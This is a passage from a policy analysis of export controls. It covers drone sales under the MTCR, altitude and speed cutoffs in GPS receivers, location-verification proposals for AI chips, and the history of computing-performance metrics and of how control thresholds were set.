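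Ford and Karako also argue that refusals weaken allies and reduce Washington's influence. American drones come with conditions on their use and later inspections, which Chinese drones generally lack. Karako cites Ukraine, which was flying Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions. According to the Reuters report, Washington also kept large drones from Kyiv because it feared that Russia would capture the technology, a risk that reclassifying the drones as aircraft does not reduce.

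The main beneficiaries so far are not treaty allies either. Senator Bob Menendez called the 2020 decision "reckless" because he objected to sales to governments that abuse human rights, and Kimball named Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, whose air strikes had killed civilians in Yemen. Neither objection concerned the drone's range or payload. Supporters can fairly answer that the general arms sales policy exists to deal with such concerns and that a missile threshold was always a clumsy substitute. The threshold had nevertheless been an effective substitute in the Gulf.

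### Whether others will copy the method

The Arms Control Association, which published Kimball's report and Van Diepen's critique, has been most concerned with the way Washington made the changes. If one member may decide alone that a class of Category I exports no longer deserves a strong presumption of denial, the other 34 may do the same. Van Diepen expects the United States to find it harder to object when another government claims the same "national discretion" to sell missile technology to its friends, including some American adversaries. He is particularly worried about space rockets, because Washington has long opposed Iranian and North Korean launchers on the ground that they are interchangeable with ballistic missiles, and the Biden memorandum treats the two differently.

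Ford replied that a rule nobody can update will eventually break, and that a careful exception keeps members inside the regime. Consensus had failed after two years of meetings, so his realistic alternatives were to wait or to act alone. But his exception included a speed limit, while the policy that replaced it has no published limit and is less careful as a result.

Karako is more willing to accept the drawbacks, and would leave the regime if it could not accommodate sales to allies. He would also like to keep its "no undercut" practice, under which members refuse an export that another member has already refused. That would be hard to combine with the rest of his program, because other governments follow American refusals partly in return for American restraint.

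There is little public evidence on whether copying has begun. According to Ford, members have said almost nothing about when, if ever, they consider the presumption overcome. A government could adopt the American reading and export a Category I drone without announcing a change of policy.

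## Speed and altitude limits in satellite navigation receivers

Many satellite navigation receivers stop reporting their position above a certain altitude or speed. Engineers call these cutoffs "CoCom limits". Whether a company can export a large drone depends partly on how officials interpret the missile rules, but receiver makers mostly avoid that problem by programming the limits into their products.

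A receiver can enforce such a limit because it measures its own height and speed. The satellites of GPS, the American navigation system, broadcast to everyone, and each receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several signals. The satellites can't withhold their signals from a missile alone, so the cutoff has to be in the receiver. The cutoff requires no customs inspection and keeps working after the buyer resells the unit. But it affects every owner, and it can't distinguish a missile from a research rocket flying at the same speed.

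### The old rule and the current one

The US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, used to include GPS receivers designed to give a position above 60,000 feet (18.3 km) "and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater" (514 m/s). *US Munitions List Category XV*, a help page from the software company Deltek, reproduces the wording. The same entry covered receivers that could decrypt the military GPS signal, used special antennas against jamming, or were designed for drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

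The Commerce Department's dual-use list repeated these criteria in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001), to tell exporters which receivers the State Department controlled. Receivers that met none of them faced much lighter controls, so manufacturers had good reason to build in a cutoff. *Export laws don't just affect crypto* (Green, 1996), a mailing-list post, quoted the specifications of one receiver that worked up to 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots. The fine print offered a version for speeds of up to 25,000 knots in the United States. That is faster than a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth, so the 1,000-knot limit clearly came from the law and had little to do with engineering.

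The State Department reorganized the receiver entries in 2016. Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a Commerce Department presentation, describes the rules as of March 2022, which no longer include the 60,000-foot condition. The rules now use the MTCR's speed criterion, which covers receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can provide navigation information at more than 600 m/s. The munitions list covers military receivers of this kind, and the Commerce list covers civilian ones. Typical commercial GPS units fall under a less restrictive entry, and receivers for spacecraft have their own entry.

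The current definition is looser than the old one on speed but stricter on altitude. A receiver limited to 550 m/s could meet the old definition if it worked above 60,000 feet, but it is too slow to meet the current one. An airborne receiver that works at 650 m/s, but only below 60,000 feet, meets the current definition although it did not meet the old one.

The name "CoCom limits" is still used, although CoCom closed in 1994 and the 60,000-foot rule is no longer in force. Gizmodo's *Your GPS Doesn’t Work at Mach 2* gives the popular explanation that the limits were meant to keep GPS out of Soviet-bloc missiles. Some engineers use the name "ITAR limits", which is more accurate for the 60,000-foot wording because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations contain the munitions list.

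### What "and" means

The old rule applied only to receivers designed to work above the altitude limit and at or above the speed limit at the same time. The table compares four vehicles against both conditions. The sounding rocket, a research rocket that flies into space for a few minutes and falls back, is climbing to a peak of 100 km.

| Vehicle | Altitude | Speed | Above 60,000 ft? | At least 1,000 knots? | Both? |
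|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 12 km | about 220 m/s | no | no | no |
| Weather balloon | 30 km | tens of m/s | yes | no | no |
| Sounding rocket | 50 km | about 990 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| Satellite in low orbit | 320 km | about 7,700 m/s | yes | yes | yes |

The 600 m/s criterion gives the same results for speed, with a wide margin on both sides. A ballistic missile needs roughly 1,700 m/s to fly 300 km, by the simplest formula, and no airliner in service comes near 600 m/s.

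A sounding rocket slows as it climbs, and for about 100 seconds around its peak it moves at less than 514 m/s. A receiver that followed the old rule exactly could work again during that time, because the rocket no longer meets both conditions.

The balloon never meets the speed condition, so the rule did not restrict its receiver. In *GPS at 60,000 feet*, McGaw (2013), an engineer on a NASA balloon project, wrote that his team flew commercial Trimble receivers up to 120,000 feet. But another Trimble product, the Copernicus, cuts out when it exceeds either limit and resets continuously until it is back within both, according to *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a notice from the vendor Raveon. On a balloon climbing to 30 km, it would give no positions above 18 km. Wei, in *COCOM Limits*, quotes an encyclopedia passage saying that manufacturers differ on whether exceeding one limit is enough to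 trigger the cutoff, so a balloon team has to check each model.

Stopping at either limit is over-compliance. Under the old rule, the altitude cutoff gained the manufacturer nothing, because a receiver that stopped at 1,000 knots at any altitude could never have met both conditions. Such a receiver would also have worked on every balloon. Manufacturers may have added the altitude cutoff out of caution, since breaking arms export law can be very expensive and few customers take a receiver above 60,000 feet.

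### What weakened the limit

Receivers have no counterpart to the physical difficulty that has protected the missile threshold. Motion shifts the frequency of the signals a receiver picks up, and faster motion shifts it more. In the exchange that McGaw joined, another engineer, Jim Lux, pointed out that ordinary receivers already cope with satellites moving at 3 to 4 km/s. Orbital flight would add about 7 km/s, a shift of some 20 parts per million. He suspected they could handle that too, though he thought the rate at which the shift changes might be harder to follow. If he is right, a controlled receiver and an uncontrolled one can have much the same hardware.

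Foreign availability has grown as well. Russia, the European Union and China now run their own global constellations, and manufacturers in many countries build receivers for all of them. The old munitions entry named only GPS. The current rules cover any satellite navigation system, but they still can't bind a manufacturer in China, which is not a member of the MTCR.

Software has also weakened manufacturers' control over the limits. In a conventional receiver, a dedicated chip runs the manufacturer's program, which includes the cutoff. A software receiver does the same calculations on a general-purpose processor, with a program that a university group or a hobbyist may have written, so there may be no manufacturer to build in a limit.

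Commercial space companies need receivers that work far beyond both limits, because every satellite in low orbit exceeds them. Kim notes that exporters can send spacecraft receivers to 37 American allies without an individual license if they meet the conditions of a license exception. He also quotes a presidential directive to reduce unnecessary controls on civil GPS, provided this does not compromise security. He adds that the control on navigation satellites themselves may need revision so that it does not cover commercial constellations in low orbit.

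The cutoffs probably still hinder a buyer who can only use a receiver as sold. But a government that can build a missile with a 300 km range is unlikely to have much trouble finding a suitable receiver. The speed limit also does not affect slow weapons such as Shahed drones and subsonic cruise missiles, which fly within the same limits as airliners. For these, officials have to rely on other criteria, such as whether the receiver has an anti-jamming antenna or was designed for a missile.

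### The 1998 proposal for computers

American officials could also have considered a built-in limit for computers. In the late 1990s, a buyer in Russia or China could import a computer below the licensing threshold and later add enough processor boards to exceed it. In 1998, GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had broken the rules this way, and they produced no evidence that any had.

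It still recommended that the Commerce Department, with four other agencies, evaluate ways to prevent it. One option was to license each computer based on the highest performance a buyer could expand it to. Another was to require physical changes to computers bound for countries such as Russia and China, so that nobody could upgrade them past the permitted level. The Defense Department replied that it would consider additional safeguards in its continuing review of export controls. The Commerce Department did not comment on the recommendation.

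GAO now lists the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", but that label overstates what was done. According to the note below it, the Commerce and Defense Departments studied a few replacements for the performance measure, did not examine the options GAO had suggested, and planned no further action. So there is no official study of whether the physical changes would have worked. They would not have stopped buyers from linking many smaller machines together, which a later GAO report gave as the reason controls on individual computers were ineffective.

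### Location checks on AI chips

Smuggling brought built-in controls back into the debate. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them in a third country and ship them on. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters about a plan to make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips without the proper license from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The second measure would be a usage limit built into the device, like the one in a GPS receiver.

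Congress has since focused on tracking. The May 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. By July, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered several methods, including on-site audits, certification by American companies and electronic checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 allowed the department a year. In June, Huizenga's *Chip Security* (2026), an amendment to the annual defense bill, called for first assessing possible mechanisms.

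*The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, quotes a clause saying the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The history of GPS receivers supports leaving out such shutdowns. Balloon teams lost some tracking data because of a cautious manufacturer's cutoff, but a similar mistake in a data center could idle thousands of legally purchased chips.

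The act was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the text. An advocate for AI safety legislation, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%.

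An electronic check of a chip's location would probably use timing, since satellite signals are too weak to be dependable inside a data center. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 km away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The research center CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China,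 but not which building it is in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company announced on November 30 that it would require foreign firms that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Even so, the announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general.

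Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. The clause on kill switches addresses only part of this objection, because a chip that can't be shut down remotely may still have flaws in the software that responds to the server. The added risk depends on the design.

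Other critics think the act is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects to the one-year deadline. She also notes that the committee's version lets the department rely on "periodic" inspections, which smugglers could prepare for if the dates were predictable. She points out that nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits.

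A location check also can't show what a chip is doing or for whom. In the 1990s, American officials' inspections confirmed that an exported computer was where it should be, but scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that its owner could easily hide what it was used for. Today a chip in a Malaysian data center could pass every location check while a Chinese company trained a model on it over the internet. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict such remote access.

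## How computing power is reduced to one number

Computing power, unlike a missile's range or a receiver's speed, isn't a single physical quantity that can be measured with the right instruments. One machine may be faster than another at weather forecasting but slower at codebreaking, depending on its memory, internal connections and software. Since the 1980s, American officials have used at least five measures to reduce computing power to one figure for license applications.

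Officials calculate these ratings from the operations that the hardware could perform at its theoretical peak, which real programs rarely reach. They don't time real programs because the ratings must not depend on software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), better software can double an application's speed on the same machine. The guide adds that a rating must be open to government audit.

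### Megaflops and bits per second

A megaflop is one million floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers have digits and an exponent, like scientific notation, which suits simulations that mix very large and very small quantities. A processor's peak rate is its clock speed multiplied by the number of these operations it can complete in each cycle. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles per second and could finish one addition and one multiplication in each, so its peak was 160 megaflops. According to Goodman and colleagues, the Commerce Department used this figure in 1988 when it first proposed a numerical definition of a supercomputer.

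Megaflops left out integer arithmetic and logic operations, which codebreakers use heavily. The measure also counted operations on longer, more precise numbers the same as operations on shorter ones, and it was of little use for ranking small computers that had no floating-point hardware.

The general computer controls of the 1980s used a different measure, the processing data rate, in bits per second. Officials calculated a weighted average of the bits in an instruction and the bits in the number it worked on, then divided it by the time the instruction took. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent. Processors with separate memories counted individually, however closely they worked together.

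Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed how badly this could go wrong under a then-recent version of the limits for China. One machine had 16 processors, each with its own memory and a rate of 88 million bits per second, but its official rating was only 88 million, below a limit of 100 million. Another machine had two of the same processors sharing one memory, so its rating was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million. A separate limit allowed ratings up to 155 million, but only for machines with less memory than this one had. The exporter could therefore have obtained a license for the 16-processor machine but not for the far weaker two-processor one.

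### Composite theoretical performance

CoCom adopted composite theoretical performance (CTP) in June 1990, which put large and small computers on one scale. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American control list as it stood in 2001, gives the calculation in three steps:

1. Find the rate R of each arithmetic unit, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point units, this is the rate of addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For integer units, it is a third of the rate of addition.
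2. Multiply R by a word-length adjustment, L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits in each number. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers.
3. Add the results, counting the fastest unit in full and the others at a discount.

A unit that completes 100 million 64-bit additions per second therefore has a rating of 100 MTOPS. Sixteen such units sharing a memory have a combined rating of 100 + 15 × 0.75 × 100 = 1,225 MTOPS. If the units don't share a memory, the discount grows with their number, and each unit after the 256th counts for 30 percent of its rating. Three hundred of them would be rated at 14,305 MTOPS, less than half the sum of their individual ratings, 30,000. The discounts roughly reflect the time that processors lose coordinating their work.

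CTP took very little account of communication between processors. A unit without shared memory generally received full credit if its connections carried at least 20 megabytes per second, and faster connections added nothing. By 2001 the United States separately controlled equipment that linked computers at more than 1,250 megabytes per second, over 60 times the speed needed for full credit. The formula could therefore rate a machine with mediocre connections as highly as one with excellent connections.

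Goodman and colleagues at Stanford warned in 1995 that the controls essentially missed many military applications, such as command-and-control systems, that need fast communication between computers, because CTP did not measure it. The researchers doubted that any export control could cover these applications well, and they advised the government not to assume that its policy was slowing other countries down in these areas.

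Computer companies had a different complaint, arguing that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology and that the controls made them lose sales to foreign competitors, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the rating of one processor in the Cray C90 supercomputer a decade earlier. A popular server with 32 Intel Itanium chips rated 190,000.

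The companies stood to gain from looser rules, but GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended dropping MTOPS in three reports from 2000 and 2001. GAO objected that the measure depended on the processor's clock rate and left out memory retrieval times, the connections between processors and the speed of internal data channels. CSIS thought no parameter could adequately measure a system's performance.

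Supporters of MTOPS replied that it gave everyone a common scale, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. The critics were right about its faults, but it was hard to replace. GAO considered counting processors instead and found that the industry couldn't agree on what a processor was. GAO also doubted that a count would be more accurate than MTOPS.

### Adjusted peak performance

Multimedia features in ordinary chips were one reason for replacing CTP. Chipmakers had added instructions that processed several short numbers at once, mainly for video and sound. CTP counted these operations, and so overstated the scientific power of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). CTP also didn't distinguish vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction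 to a whole list of numbers, from large collections of ordinary processors. The bureau considered the vector machines more important for national security.

The calculation had also become difficult. It sometimes required proprietary details of a machine's design, and even experts who had those details disagreed about the answer.

The United States and Japan proposed adjusted peak performance (APP) in 2005. The Wassenaar members accepted it that December, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The formula is

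APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

where R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second, counting only numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

Each processor in IBM's BlueGene/L completed four operations per cycle at 700 million cycles per second, or 0.0028 trillion operations per second. A machine with 1,024 of them had an APP of 0.3 × 0.0028 × 1,024 = 0.86 WT. Each processor in the Cray X1E, a vector machine, completed 0.018 trillion operations per second. 160 of these would match the BlueGene's peak, but their APP would be 0.9 × 0.018 × 160 = 2.6 WT, three times as much.

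The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the 0.9 weight for vector machines after looking at how they performed on important applications and a standard benchmark. It called the 0.3 weight for other machines "a rough approximation" because the efficiency of computers varied widely. The weights captured some of the effect of memory, since vector machines get closer to their peak performance partly because their memory is fast. But because there were only two weights, improving the memory of an ordinary machine would not change its rating. Officials had considered formulas that included the bandwidth of memory or of the connections between processors, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or because companies would have to hand over even more proprietary data.

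APP also depended on how processors were connected. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's worked examples, 1,024 AMD Opteron processors linked by a Cray XT3's specially designed network had an APP of 1.6 WT. Ordinary four-processor servers with processors of the same speed had an APP of 0.006 WT, no matter how many were linked by Ethernet, because the formula counted only one server.

APP's other large omission was arithmetic on short numbers. A computer that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, and one that does it slowly rates close to zero. Sun's Fire T2000 server had eight integer cores but only one shared floating-point unit. It rated 0.00011 WT, less than a fiftieth of the four-processor Opteron server's rating. The low rating did little harm, because the T2000 was a reasonable machine for serving web pages.

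The same omission matters much more for AI, because neural networks work well with 16-bit numbers and often with 8-bit ones. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The later B300 is more than twice as fast with 16-bit numbers but can perform only a little over 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second. It would therefore have a much lower APP than the H200, even though it is the better AI chip.

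### Total processing performance

The American chip rules therefore use a measure that counts short numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the chips it covers as critical for developing advanced weapons and surveillance systems, including through their use in AI. Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

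where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work in a neural network. The formula has a 2 in it because data sheets conventionally count this as two operations. An exporter can therefore take the speed on the data sheet and multiply it by the bit length. Data sheets often also advertise a doubled speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but the exporter has to use the ordinary one.

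The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,832. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion per second, but the halved bit length cancels out the doubled speed, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The other measures treat short numbers very differently. The table compares three hypothetical chips that each handle 64 trillion bits per second and work with only one length of number. Its CTP figures count each chip as a single floating-point unit.

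| Chip | Teraflops | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 64 |
| 2 trillion 32-bit operations per second | 2 | 1,333,333 | 0 | 64 |
| 4 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 4 | 2,000,000 | 0 | 64 |

The three designs have the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's rating by switching to shorter numbers. But if AI developers learn to train a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the same H200 can do up to twice as much useful work, while its TPP stays at 15,832.

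A manufacturer could also divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each with a low TPP, and let the buyer recombine them. Performance density addresses this. It is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with the more advanced, non-planar transistors. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the area and a quarter of the TPP would have the same density.

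Performance density is not very informative about a large chip that the manufacturer has deliberately slowed down. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, using a processor the same size as the H200's but with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled. The H20's TPP is 2,368 and its performance density is only about 2.9. Nvidia left the H20's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read and write memory, almost as high as the H200's. The table uses the manufacturers' approximate figures.

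| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 trillion | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP, but for some work it is more than 80 percent as fast. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, and so takes up 70 GB. To write text for a single user, the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory for each token, or piece of a word. The H200 can read 4,800 GB per second, enough for at most 69 tokens, and the H20 can manage 57. At two operations per parameter, 69 tokens take under 10 trillion operations, less than 1 percent of what the H200 can do in a second with 8-bit numbers. TPP measures only arithmetic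 capacity, and most of the H200's is unused in this case. The H200's advantage grows when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Its advantage is also larger in training, which involves much more arithmetic for each byte read.

### Adding memory bandwidth

In January 2026 the United States added memory bandwidth as a second test for chips going to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application can qualify for case-by-case review only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau named the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that pass, but it gave no reason for adding the bandwidth test.

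The second test is probably there because TPP alone would have let through slowed-down versions of newer chips. If Nvidia disabled half of the B200's arithmetic, its TPP would fall to 18,000, but it would still have 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and would generate text for a single user much faster than an H200. The second test excludes such a chip. With the H20, Nvidia had already shown that a manufacturer could reduce a chip's arithmetic speed while keeping its memory bandwidth high.

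Whether an extra parameter tightens a control depends on how the rule combines it with the others. Under the 2026 rule, a chip that exceeds either limit still faces a presumption of denial. But the original chip rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if both its processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips were high, so Nvidia kept its A800 outside the rule by slowing only the connections. Manufacturers could similarly avoid the old definition of a controlled GPS receiver by limiting either speed or altitude.

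A regulator could instead combine arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth in one formula. The time a program takes is roughly its number of operations divided by the chip's peak speed, plus the number of bytes it moves divided by the memory bandwidth. But the formula would need a standard ratio of bytes to operations, and the right ratio is very different for training a model and for generating text with it. Two separate tests avoid that choice, but officials must keep both thresholds up to date and may also restrict chips that have fast memory for some harmless purpose.

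The definitions also get longer, as officials had expected when they rejected bandwidth formulas for APP. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to specify that memory bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. When a chip reaches memory through its connections to other hardware, exporters must count that traffic as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, so that they can't leave it out of both.

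Checking the figures also takes more work. Exporters could usually calculate APP from public product literature. For chips that qualify under the 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory has to confirm the specifications before each shipment, though it may test a sample. The laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. The rule doesn't limit the last two, but exporters have to report them, along with peak power consumption. Officials can therefore see whether manufacturers are improving properties that the thresholds don't cover.

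## When a performance threshold can be justified

Once officials agree on a measure of computing power, they still have to choose the value at which controls begin. In the early 1990s, American officials mostly did this by bargaining. They put off reviews until manufacturers complained loudly enough, then negotiated a new figure with Japan. In their 1995 Stanford study, Goodman and colleagues proposed a method that others could check and repeat. Officials would first use evidence to find the range in which a threshold makes sense, and would question the control itself if no such range existed.

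The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the study to prepare for talks with Japan later that year. The researchers had about three months, from late April to late July.

### The three premises

According to the authors, controls on powerful computers depend on three premises:

1. Some work of great importance to national security needs such a computer. Without one, nobody can do the work, or they can only do it badly.
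2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to do that work.
3. The computers have features that let governments control who gets them.

If no important work needs the computers, or if no hostile country could use the results, the controls have no purpose. For example, a country gains little from calculating the shape of an advanced fighter if its factories can't build one. If governments can't control the computers, the controls can't achieve their purpose. A regulator could ask the same questions about missiles or AI models.

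According to the paper, all three premises held during the Cold War. To find out whether they still did, it converted two of them into numbers. The lower bound is set by what governments can control, and the upper bound by what military work needs.

### The lower bound

The lower bound is the performance level below which governments can't control exports effectively. In 1995, the performance of American commercial machines determined this bound. Russia, China and India had all built computers with many processors, increasingly from Western chips, but the larger American workstations and servers had overtaken those computers in performance.

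The researchers used a computer's size, age, price, ease of upgrading, sales channels and number sold to judge whether governments could control it. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen large machines that its own engineers install, but not tens of thousands of small ones that dealers resell. Companies' estimates of when tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand. Price mattered because many university and company departments could buy a machine costing less than about half a million dollars without special approval.

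Age mattered because owners replace computers quickly and sell the old ones. The authors assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its manufacturer first shipped it, when many would be in use and a secondhand market would exist. This also helped them forecast, since the computers that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already going on sale in 1995.

Using this reasoning, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000. They warned that two years might be too long, because manufacturers often made 70 to 90 percent of a workstation's lifetime sales in that time. If a model became uncontrollable after only one year, the lower bound would rise sooner.

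### The upper bound

The upper bound is the lowest performance above the lower bound that an important military application needs. If officials set the threshold higher than this, they allow the export of computers that they could have withheld and that an adversary could use for that application.

An application may need far less computing power than its users have. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but the company's senior scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A threshold based on the mainframe would have been more than 200 times too high.

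The Defense Department had a database of about 700 of its computing applications, but it mostly recorded the computers that people were using and the ones they wanted next. The researchers therefore interviewed engineers and scientists, asked them what was the least powerful computer that could do the job, and looked up its rating in MTOPS. They had time to do this for only a small fraction of the applications. The answers were also somewhat subjective, because people who routinely ask for faster computers rarely consider the slowest one they could use.

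More than two-thirds of the weapons research applications with available data could run on computers below the lower bound. The more demanding applications formed two main clusters. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included a shipboard infrared system for spotting fast, low-flying missiles. The other began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included detailed weather forecasts for military operations. Some sonar work needed more than 20,000 MTOPS.

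Computers used directly in military operations had to be especially powerful. Nearly all the operational uses the researchers examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS. Many of these computers had to produce answers immediately, and an aircraft or ship often had no room or electricity for several smaller machines.

The upper bound may be too high because these figures came from American practice. The authors noted a common claim that scientists with poor computers write better programs to compensate. If Russian or Chinese scientists had done so, they could have managed some of the same work with less computing power.

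### Choosing a value between the bounds

In mid-1995 the two bounds left a usable range of roughly 4,500 to 7,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues compared four possible ranges for a new threshold.

| Threshold | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS | Controls nearly everything that governments can control, but quickly becomes obsolete in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS | Gives up very few additional applications, and the top of the range should last through 1996 |
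| 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS | Gives up several important applications, with little good reason to do so yet |
| 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS | Unnecessarily gives up major applications, such as military weather forecasting |

A government would have lost little by setting the threshold just under 7,000 MTOPS, because hardly any important application needed a computer between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers would not have gained much at first either, because they had sold only a few dozen machines of about 7,000 MTOPS worldwide, at several million dollars each. But the price was expected to fall below a million dollars within one to three years, which would greatly increase demand.

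The study left the final choice to officials, who could set the threshold near either bound depending on how cautious they wanted to be. When the Clinton administration raised its thresholds in January 1996, it relied on the study as a key part of its evidence.

### How quickly the range closes

The forecasts give a rough idea of how long any threshold could have lasted. Suppose the lower bound was 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995 and 7,500 MTOPS 18 months later. If it grew at a constant rate, it doubled every

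18 × ln 2 / ln(7,500 / 4,500) ≈ 24 months.

The time it would take to reach a performance level P is then 18 × ln(P / 4,500) / ln(7,500 / 4,500) months.

| Level | Military work that needs it | Time from mid-1995 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 MTOPS | Start of the lower cluster | 16 months | Autumn 1996 |
| 10,000 MTOPS | Start of the higher cluster | 28 months | Autumn 1997 |
| 20,000 MTOPS | Advanced sonar development | 53 months | Late 1999 |

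Constant growth is a simplification. The paper's own estimates for individual years were about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, a slow rise followed by a jump. On those figures, the lower bound would pass 7,000 during 1997 rather than in autumn 1996.

Once the lower bound has passed 7,000, a threshold of 7,000 no longer prevents anyone from doing the work in the lower cluster. The upper bound then moves up to the next important application, at about 10,000, and officials can set a new threshold below that. They can repeat this only while some important work still needs a computer they can control. When none does, no threshold is valid, because a low one would cover computers that anyone can get and a high one would cover computers that no important military work requires.

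The range could also disappear if the most powerful computers on sale were hardly faster than the uncontrollable ones. The authors thought neither outcome was close. In June 1995, at least 250 of the world's 500 most powerful computer installations were above the lower bound, and people had always invented new uses for faster computers.

They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year. Even on that schedule, by the calculation above, a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS adopted in mid-1995 would have had only about four months of useful life left at its first review.

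### GAO's objections

In 1997, Congress learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons organizations had obtained American high-performance computers after the 1996 changes. Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to examine the basis for those changes. In September 1998, GAO reported two main problems with the Stanford study.

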